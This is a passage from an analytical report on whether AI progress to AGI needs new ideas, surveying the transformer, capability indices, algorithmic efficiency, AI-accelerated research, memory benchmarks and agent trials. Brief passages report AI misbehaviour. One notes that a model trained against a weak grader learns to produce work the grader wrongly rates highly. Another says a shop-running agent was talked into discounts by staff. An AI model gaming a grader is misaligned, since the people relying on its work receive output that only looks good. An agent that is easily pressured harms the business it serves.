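On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity without any external force. They computed an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. OpenAI's method could not solve this version of the problem. Specialists already had Alpöge and Buckmaster's strategy in mind, and Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity,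 and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as "one of the expected paths".

The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that he and Anthropic's Claude developed it over about six weeks. The proof consists of roughly 17 million lines of Lean code in about 175,000 files, with no accompanying paper. The organisations behind Lean certified it the next day. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of the Langlands program, a project begun in the 1960s to connect number theory with other branches of mathematics.

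The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a major advance that anyone can check, but almost nobody can yet say whether it required a new concept. It draws on decades of existing theory, so it seems to combine known ideas, but its millions of lines could also contain a new one. Luke Sernau and collaborators have produced a version of about 76,000 lines, which should make the question easier to answer.

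People supplied more of the plan for a physics result that month. The physicist Nathaniel Craig proposed a strategy for defining the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, on a grid of points. GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof.

### The transformer

The transformer is the obvious candidate for a fundamental breakthrough, since every advance described here after AlphaGo depends on language models built with it. Before 2017, the leading translation networks were recurrent, meaning they processed a sentence one word at a time. Training them was slow because they couldn't start on the tenth word until they had finished the ninth.

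*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrent part and relied on attention, in which a network calculates how relevant every other word is to the one it is processing. During training, a transformer can therefore process all the words of a text at once, which suits graphics chips well. The paper's transformer set a record for English–German translation after three and a half days of training on eight chips.

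The transformer also looks like an assembly of existing parts. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had introduced attention for translation in 2014, as an addition to a recurrent network. By 2016, other researchers had let the words of a single text attend to one another. The transformer's shortcut connections and its method of keeping signals at a stable size, both of which make deep networks trainable, date from 2015 and 2016. Vaswani and colleagues added a way to run several attention calculations side by side, but their boldest step was to remove the recurrent network.

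Specialists had identified the bottleneck and proposed at least three other designs to remove it, but they had not foreseen how much would follow. The paper was mainly about translation, and nobody reading it in 2017 could have known that models using the same design would write software eight years later.

### How far to trust the labels

Two careful people could classify all these advances differently because they define "breakthrough" differently. One might require that at least one main part of the advance had no published precedent. The other might call an advance a breakthrough if capable people had already failed to reach the same goal with similar parts.

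| Advance | Judged by whether a main part was new | Judged by whether others had failed with similar parts |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Combination | Breakthrough |
| Reasoning models | Combination | Breakthrough |
| Coding agents of late 2025 | Refinement | Refinement |
| Navier–Stokes proof | Combination with new technical ideas | Breakthrough |
| Transformer | Combination | Breakthrough |

The two standards give the same result only for the coding agents. The first is too strict to be useful, because if even the transformer is just a combination, almost nothing in the history of AI was a breakthrough, and saying that AGI needs no breakthrough means very little. The second is too loose, because it counts AlphaGo as a breakthrough even if the Go network of the early 1990s failed largely for lack of computing power.

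The definition of a fundamental breakthrough used here is stricter still, because it requires that the advance was necessary. Even the transformer may not have been. In 2023 Gu and Dao published *Mamba*, a design that carries information forward through a text much as a recurrent network does. It matched or beat transformers of the same size in tests of models with up to about three billion weights. Without the transformer, the field might still have reached today's language models, though perhaps years later. But Mamba could draw on six years of experience with transformers, so its success doesn't settle whether the transformer was necessary.

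Inventions look easier in hindsight because anyone can trace an advance back to its parts once it exists. Before then, a researcher has to choose from everything published, and a field with 1,000 known techniques offers about 166 million ways to combine three of them. Most of these combinations would be useless, and knowing which to try can be as hard as inventing a new technique.

Predictions such as those in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario avoid this problem because they show that somebody could foresee a step from the techniques of the time. Independent discovery is weaker evidence that a step was foreseeable. A team at Facebook was also combining neural networks with tree search for Go in late 2015, which suggests that anyone in the field could have come up with the idea. DeepSeek's model is less informative because its researchers already knew from o1 that this kind of model worked.

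### What a list of successes can show about AGI

All these cases are successes, which limits what they can show about AGI. Suppose ten obstacles stand between today's AI and AGI, and known techniques can remove seven of them but the other three need a new idea. Developers will probably remove the seven first. Anyone who then studies the removed obstacles will find that known techniques were enough every time, which is also what they would find if none of the ten needed a new idea.

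A fairer study would include combinations that disappointed. In 2014, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka connected a neural network to an external memory that it could learn to read from and write to, and called the result a neural Turing machine. The idea was sensible and aimed at a weakness that AI still has, but it never became a standard part of language models. New concepts fail too, and nobody keeps a full list of failed combinations or failed concepts, so the success rate of combinations is unknown.

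The record of people who said a task needed a new idea is similarly lopsided. A known method can refute such a claim in a day by succeeding at the task, as coding agents did with software projects. Nothing can confirm it as quickly, because decades of failure might only mean that nobody had found the right combination or had enough computing power. Counting refuted claims will therefore make sceptics look worse than they are.

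In each of these successes, developers could measure results quickly. A game of Go has a winner, a translation has a score, a program passes or fails its tests, and Lean accepts or rejects a proof. Developers could therefore try many combinations of techniques and keep the ones that worked. Progress on continual learning can't be measured as quickly, so the problem might remain unsolved for a long time even if known techniques could solve it.

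## Measurements of where capability gains come from

Researchers have tried to estimate how much an advance contributed and how much of the progress around it came simply from bigger computers, since knowing the advance's components doesn't show either. They place many models on one scale of capability, estimate how much the added computing power alone would have raised the scores, and attribute the rest to better methods.

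### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best models soon saturate any single benchmark, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

The method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. The predicted score is σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best reproduce the known scores. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test are still placed on the same scale, as long as other models link their tests.

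A single number leaves out some differences. For example, Claude models did better than the method predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

On the study's original scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best score rose by about 0.55 a year. On the published ECI, which uses larger numbers, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied that record within days. The 20-point gain from Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Fable 5.2 in a year is well above the trend, though each score has a margin of error of a few points and Epoch AI keeps updating the scale.

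Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the trend had already steepened in April 2024, with the best score growing almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. That is five months before OpenAI released o1, so either the date is slightly off or something other than o1 contributed at first. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting such changes on artificial data with no acceleration, it wrongly found one 38% of the time on average, so a single apparent acceleration in one series is weak evidence.

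However, other measures give a similar result. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested which curve best predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

Simple forecasts remained useful despite the speed-up. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood in September 2024, a particularly bad time to do so because reasoning models were just arriving, and the forecast was only slightly too low a year later.

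A more basic objection is that "twice as fast" assumes one point means the same amount of improvement everywhere on the index. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has this property. For example, Ho and colleagues found that time horizons grow exponentially with the capability score, so a steady gain of 0.55 a year corresponds to horizons that double about every four months. Progress that is steady in index points therefore accelerates when measured in hours.

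### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency has risen sixfold if new methods need only a sixth of the computing power for the same capability. Retraining old models to check this would be very expensive, so Ho and colleagues inferred it from existing ones:

1. They took three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the models differ in size but share the same methods and data, so differences in capability show what extra computing power is worth. On average, doubling it added about 0.12 to the capability score.
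2. They subtracted this effect from the scores of the leading models. What remained still rose by about 0.30 a year.
3. They calculated how much extra computing power would have produced the same rise. The answer was about six times as much each year.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain because it depends on the first step. Estimates from the three Llama families were fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold a year, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why the newest family was so different. Their full range is from no gain to a fiftyfold gain. The estimate also counts better training data as a better method.

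Suppose computing power grew fourfold in a year, close to the recent average for notable models, while better methods raised efficiency sixfold. The combined gain would be 4 × 6 = 24-fold. Because the two gains multiply, researchers usually divide the credit on a logarithmic scale, which gives methods ln 6 ÷ ln 24, or about 56%. Ho and colleagues' capability scores give nearly the same share, since methods account for about 0.30 of the annual rise of 0.55. But the share could be anywhere from zero to 74% across their range for the sixfold estimate.

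People closer to the laboratories tend to give methods more of the credit. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of capability gains to methods. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate how fast training runs have grown, they will also give computing power too much of the credit.

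Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with his other claim, because researchers need a lot of it for experiments even when the final training run is modest. But it makes the division between computing power and methods less meaningful, since researchers used some of the computing power to find the methods.

### Which innovations produced the gains

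An annual rate doesn't show how many ideas produced it. A sixfold gain in efficiency could come from one invention or from 19 separate improvements of 10% each.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace gains in training efficiency to particular innovations. They started from an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then took a small modern transformer, swapped individual components for older ones and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the newer components reduced the computing power needed by less than half. All the changes they tested, including the transformer itself, together gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate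 effects. Adding published estimates for innovations they didn't test still left the total below 100-fold.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading recurrent networks before 2017, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a low standard of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Extended to the computing budgets of 2023, it reached 352-fold. Their full reconstruction comes to about 3,360-fold:

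| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 budgets | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The change in balance between model size and training data involved no new technique. In 2020 a group including Kaplan and Amodei published a rule for dividing computing power between the two. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that the rule gave too little weight to data. This report's definitions class the change as refinement, but it contributed more than all the other small changes together.

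Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress is highly concentrated and that future gains may depend on fundamentally new architectures. Their study is the best quantitative evidence that large ideas matter more than small ones, but it relies on a very long extrapolation. Their largest transformer had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a leading model, and the result depends heavily on how quickly LSTMs improve with size. They also compared the transformer with a 2012-style LSTM, not a later recurrent design such as Mamba. Their reconstruction is lower than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, a gap that better data or many small innovations could explain.

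Small improvements can also add up to large gains. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, an average of about 4.4% each. Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. Some improvements were larger than others, and one produced Muon, a new method of adjusting a model's weights. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* notes that developers have since used Muon to train the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. However, the contest keeps the model small, so it favours tweaks and can't reveal ideas whose benefits appear only at scale.

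Gundlach and colleagues' results also raise doubts about the annual rate. If an old invention becomes more valuable as budgets grow, measured efficiency can rise every year without any new inventions. Their example is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word. A series of ever larger models of this type would appear to gain about 63% in efficiency each year when compared with an LSTM, but would have a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer.

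*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a formula to show how the usual method can credit algorithms with gains that came from computing power. The method assumes that capability equals the quality of algorithms multiplied by computing power, *C* = *A* × *T*, and calculates *A* by dividing *C* by *T*. Suppose that in fact *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, so that better algorithms help only when there is enough computing power to use them. If *A* stays at 10 while *T* doubles from 3 to 6, capability rises from 9 to 36. The usual method would show *A* doubling from 3 to 6, although it hadn't changed. The paper also suggests that researchers may have developed methods that suit large scale because they expected budgets to grow. In either case, nobody can say how much progress would have occurred without the extra computing power.

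### What post-training, scaffolds and tools add

Measures of pretraining efficiency miss much of what has changed since 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published trends in their models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a newly pretrained model predicts text. Kaplan says loss has a similar limit, because it doesn't measure anything that reinforcement learning adds afterwards.

That addition is easiest to measure when developers start from a fixed pretrained model, as DeepSeek did when it more than quadrupled a model's score on a mathematics contest. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a tenfold increase adds about 0.39, or roughly eight months of progress at the usual rate. Reasoning models are also much more expensive to run, so part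 of the gain came from moving the cost from training to use.

Scaffolds can matter just as much. OpenAI noted in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of a set of real software problems with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. Tools can help even a model that already performs well. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o4-mini scored 92.7% on a mathematics contest without tools and 99.5% when it could run Python code, which eliminated over 90% of its errors. The review *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023) found that most techniques of this kind improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would.

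These measurements show directly that integration can produce large gains. The gains are harder to add up than the pretraining figures because the benefit of a scaffold depends on the model inside it, and a weak model can't make use of good tools.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI systems now do part of the research, some of the improvement in methods is due to them. METR's investigation at Anthropic is the most detailed attempt to measure their contribution. Some of the details are redacted, but METR was able to publish one of the main calculations behind its estimate that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before.

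Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep.

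Staff reported a far greater speedup in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Anthropic's engineers were also merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall progress by only 15–20%, because engineering is one part of research work and experiments also need computing power.

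METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is more doubtful than the acceleration itself. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. But Tadepalli (2026, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*) argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which the speed of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If AI tripled the effective amount of research labour and Anthropic tripled the computing power for experiments, progress would be three times as fast. With the extra labour alone, it would be only 1.8 times as fast. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the actual acceleration below 50%.

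This may understate AI's role, because Anthropic had more reason to buy computing power for experiments once AI could help design and run them. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment.

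The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In that article, the term includes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models. His statement and the October report could both be true, because if improvements become harder to find each year, a company may need AI's help just to keep progressing at the same rate. But neither the report nor the interview is independent evidence, and a faster release schedule doesn't necessarily mean capabilities are growing faster.

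### Pace and missing ideas

AI capabilities have grown faster since 2024 than before on several measures, and their growth probably sped up again at Anthropic in late 2025. Nobody knows by how much, and evidence for a similar change at other laboratories is weaker. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

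That finding is about well-specified tasks, and it doesn't settle whether AGI needs a new idea. Efficiency estimates compare how much computing power two methods need to reach the same capability, so researchers can't make them for an ability that no model has. The ECI can also keep rising while models lack such an ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that its benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning and cover only part of useful work.

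A smooth trend does not show whether progress came from many small improvements or one large idea. Katja Grace's 2013 review of chess, Go and several other fields, quoted in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that algorithms tended to improve incrementally, along a fairly smooth curve over several years. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the transformer, a single design from 2017, could have produced such a curve on its own, because its advantage grew as computing budgets increased.

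Better disclosure would help explain the pace of AI progress more than it would help answer this question. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power. Those figures could help outsiders test METR's and Tadepalli's explanations, but they wouldn't show whether the research had produced a new concept. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff saw early signs that this might change.

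## Missing abilities and trials of agents in realistic work

If integration is enough for AGI, developers should be able to close the remaining gaps by giving existing models better memory, tools and training. In October 2025 AISI identified eight such gaps through a literature review, a workshop and interviews with experts inside and outside the institute. Its public summary describes six: tasks that are hard to check, tasks that take people a long time, complex environments, reliability, adaptability and original insight.

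AISI says it mostly interviewed experts who thought continued scaling would be enough for AGI. It still concluded that AI would need further advances in all of these areas before it could reliably automate most cognitive work. The list may be incomplete, because experts who think the current approach is fundamentally wrong might have named other gaps.

The limit on task length has moved fastest since then. AISI extended METR's trend, in which task length was then doubling about every seven months, and predicted that by 2030 AI would complete month-long tasks half the time. By September 2026 AI could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and METR's latest doubling time was 3.6 months. At that pace AI would be able to complete tasks that take a working month, or about 170 hours, in spring 2027.

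### Where GPT-5 lost points

The test by Hendrycks and colleagues shows in more detail what was missing in 2025. GPT-5 scored 57%, and three memory abilities accounted for about 22 of the 43 missing points. It got none of the ten points for long-term memory storage, which the test defines as the ability to keep learning new information. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), a reanalysis of the scores, breaks down the other two. GPT-5 earned about four points out of ten for working memory, with full marks on text and none on sound. It also earned about four out of ten for retrieving what it had learned in training, because it got no credit for avoiding hallucinations.

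A plain average may make such gaps look too small. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be called generally intelligent, however well it scores on other abilities. An alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A system with nine perfect scores and one zero gets 90% on a plain average but zero on a geometric mean. The geometric mean suits a job that requires every ability, while a plain average is more suitable when tools or colleagues can make up for a weakness.

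Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to fix most of these gaps, partly because scores were already rising quickly. On a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, compared with 88.9% for people. On a test of memory for spatial layouts, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. They also argued that some apparent failures of reasoning are failures of visual perception, because top models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when someone describes the puzzles in words.

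Their evidence is weaker for intuitive physics. The best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible, so there was no trend to extrapolate. Khoja and Hiscott expected general progress to improve this ability too, but LeCun thinks it needs a more fundamental advance.

Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Even with perfect scores everywhere else, a model would need more than half the points for long-term memory storage to pass 95%. Khoja later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast. The Hendrycks and colleagues website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so no official score shows how much newer models have closed the gap.

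### Memory after deployment

The most direct way to make a model learn on the job would be to keep training it on its own experience. This is difficult because a neural network spreads information across all its weights, so training on new material can overwrite what it learned earlier. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, contrasts this with the brain, where the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in largely separate groups of neurons, so they don't automatically overwrite older ones.

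Researchers have built models that adjust their own weights in response to new examples. AISI would treat the spread of such methods from demonstrations to real products as an early sign of progress. But the absence of continual learning from products doesn't prove that nobody knows how to build it, because companies have reasons not to release it even if it works. They normally test one model and then serve it to everyone. A model that kept learning would change after the test, and separate copies for each customer would all change differently.

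Developers mostly use substitutes that don't change the model's weights, such as written notes and a longer context window (the amount of text a model can work with at once). According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can keep notes in the coding tool Codex when it moves to a new context window and search the earlier ones.

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows how much such substitutes can matter. An agent plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In July 2026 OpenAI noticed that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages when a conversation became too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from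 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. The amount of text the model produced fell to about a sixth. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later found an even larger effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on a set of games that ARC Prize keeps mostly private. In one, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations.

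| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Better memory helped Astra more than any amount of extra reasoning, and it cost less. Both columns used the same model, so the improvement came from the software around it. This is one of the field's clearest examples of integration closing a gap.

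ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people to learn a new game, but when its reasoning was preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. It invented a compact notation for each game to keep track of objects and plans.

Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, points out that Astra discards its notation after each game and can't build on it in later tasks. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize doesn't consider the result proof of AGI and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes.

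### Learning from practice

A better test of continual learning is whether an agent improves when it repeats a difficult task. Epoch AI built such a test from Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness, played mostly with cards. Models are unlikely to have memorised the game, and the part used in the test takes an experienced person two to four hours to play. An agent plays that part ten or more times, can keep notes, and knows that only the last few attempts count. Each attempt is scored on 21 objectives.

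Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported almost no learning by three leading models, which made no progress over as many as 30 attempts and stayed far below an expert's score of 20. They kept making the mistake of pursuing objectives without first dealing with threats that used up their cards. An expert could play about 15 rounds each day before running out of cards, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 managed fewer than eight. The models also tried few of the 32 basic types of deck, even though the choice of deck could double the maximum score.

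Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide written by an experienced player. This added only two to three and a half objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more. The models were therefore poor at applying lessons written by others, as well as at writing down good ones themselves.

Agents' measured ability to learn from practice improved within months. To measure learning, Epoch AI compares an agent's better score in the last two of ten attempts with its better score in a separate run of two attempts. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that in July the difference was close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one version of the experiment, and other leading models had gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* describes Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as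 the first models to improve substantially over ten attempts.

The comparison with people is approximate. Epoch AI recruited 15 players, two of whom dropped out, and measured how much they improved between their first two attempts and their last two. This may exaggerate human learning, because people knew the first attempts wouldn't count, while the AI agents in the short run tried to score as high as possible from the start. If so, the models are even closer to people than measured.

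The agents could carry lessons from one attempt to the next only through notes and automatic summaries, both of which already existed in July. The models mainly got better at using them. Epoch AI observed that more capable models take better notes. It also changed its instructions, the context length and one rule of the game over those months, which may explain some of the progress. The companies may also have trained their models on similar games, or with methods they haven't published. Even so, these results are good evidence against the idea that a model with fixed weights can't learn from practice.

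*When Memories Get Good* argues that longer contexts and better notes will make this kind of continual learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027 without any theoretical breakthrough. Its author had found that older models often brought up irrelevant notes, but newer ones were better at ignoring them. The prediction has held up so far, at least in games, but games are weaker evidence about jobs. Ten attempts at one game produce a few pages of lessons, while an employee picks up thousands of small facts and habits over several years. Some of these, such as knowing when a client is unhappy, are hard to put into words.

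Many people therefore still think continual learning needs a new idea. AISI reports that some of its interviewees considered AGI impossible without it, and that current systems have no natural way to do it on their own. Khoja and Hiscott expect it to take a breakthrough, and think relying on a long context becomes impractical over weeks or months. They also quote Amodei, who said in August 2025 that many ideas "very close to the ideas we have now" might achieve it. A trial comparing an agent that keeps notes with one whose weights change, over several months in the same job, would test these opinions, but nobody has published one.

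### Work that is hard to check

Models could be trained on work without an answer key by having AI systems grade each attempt, an approach Brockman described that uses known techniques. This can work if judging is easier than doing. Many people who couldn't write a good novel can recognise one, and a grader only slightly better than the writer could still provide a useful signal. But a model trained against a poor grader will learn to produce work that the grader wrongly rates highly. In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so AI graders may not be good enough in every field.

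Office work is a useful test because it mixes checkable parts with matters of judgement. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarised the result in October as "not yet". In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models, including the two that led Epoch AI's own capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee. This is one organisation's standard, and its staff study AI for a living, so they may be demanding judges of articles about it. But their standard is the one that matters for automating their jobs, and the result shows that a record score on a capabilities index doesn't guarantee good work in an ordinary office.

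AISI proposed measuring progress by officially judged wins in competitions that no computer can mark, such as essay prizes. This would avoid relying on a developer's own graders, but a single win would be weak evidence of progress if the developer had entered hundreds of essays.

### Agents in charge of a shop

Running even a small business is harder to specify than a benchmark task. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office in 2025, choosing stock, setting prices and answering customers. AISI cited the shop's failure to make a profit as an example of a gap. The model sold some goods below cost and let staff talk it into discounts.

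That December, Anthropic described a second trial in which it used newer models, gave the agent better records of customers and costs, and made it follow a checklist before quoting a price or delivery date. The shop then lost money much less often. Anthropic thought the checklists were among the most useful changes, whereas a second agent acting as chief executive helped little. Better models and ordinary office procedures therefore overcame the problem in AISI's original example. But staff could still mislead the shopkeeper. It was ready to agree to a contract for the future delivery of onions until somebody pointed out that such contracts are illegal in the United States.

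An AI running a real shop in San Francisco has done worse. Huxiu reports that it fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without checking and lost $62,000 in its first four months. The loss alone doesn't show much, because many new shops lose money at first and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. The late rent and careless approvals are more informative, because avoiding them takes no special insight. A reminder or a staffing calendar might have prevented them, as the checklist prevented mistakes in Anthropic's shop. It is harder to foresee which checks a business will need.

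In AI Village, another of AISI's examples, several agents with their own computers work together on open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. More recently, the agents had to train a model to be their leader. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites poor choice of training data as one of the main causes of failure in this case, and adding agents doesn't help much if they all share the same weakness.

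### Two attempts at open-ended research

Most of the experts AISI interviewed considered AI's lack of original scientific insight a major shortcoming. AI-written papers had tended to recycle existing ideas or pursue uninteresting ones. Since then AI has solved famous mathematical problems, but people had already stated those problems, and a computer could check the answers. In much other research, a large part of the work is deciding what to ask and what would count as a good answer.

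Kirgis and colleagues tested this with two AI papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public, so agents couldn't find the answers online. Agents received each paper's central question and had to write their own paper on it. The first question was whether researchers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The second was how to detect when changes in the data have made a model for analysing tables less accurate. Researchers who had spent months on the original papers graded the results.

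The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 to spend on the model, and rented graphics chips for experiments. One paper scored 2 ("reject") and the other 1 ("strong reject") on the conference's six-point scale. One reviewer objected that the agent had tested a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work.

Before the trial, twelve of the study's coauthors had predicted how it would go, though not all of them answered every question.

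| Possible outcome | What the coauthors expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance | Median chance of 30% | No |
| Some findings of interest to the original authors | Median chance of 60% | Yes, minor ones |
| Shortcuts a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected them | Yes |
| A loop of errors the agent couldn't resolve | 9 of 11 expected one | No |
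| Selective use of results | 7 of 11 expected it | No significant case found |

The coauthors underestimated the agents' engineering ability. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. They were also more honest than most of the coauthors expected, and gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

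Both agents failed mainly at deciding what to do next. They started with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors', then rejected the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours and spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that the problem couldn't be solved as proposed. Neither started over, and both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

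The agents could send drafts to several AI reviewers, and over about fifteen rounds their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. If AI can judge research better than it can do research, developers could use its judgements as a training signal. But both papers were bad, so the trial couldn't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

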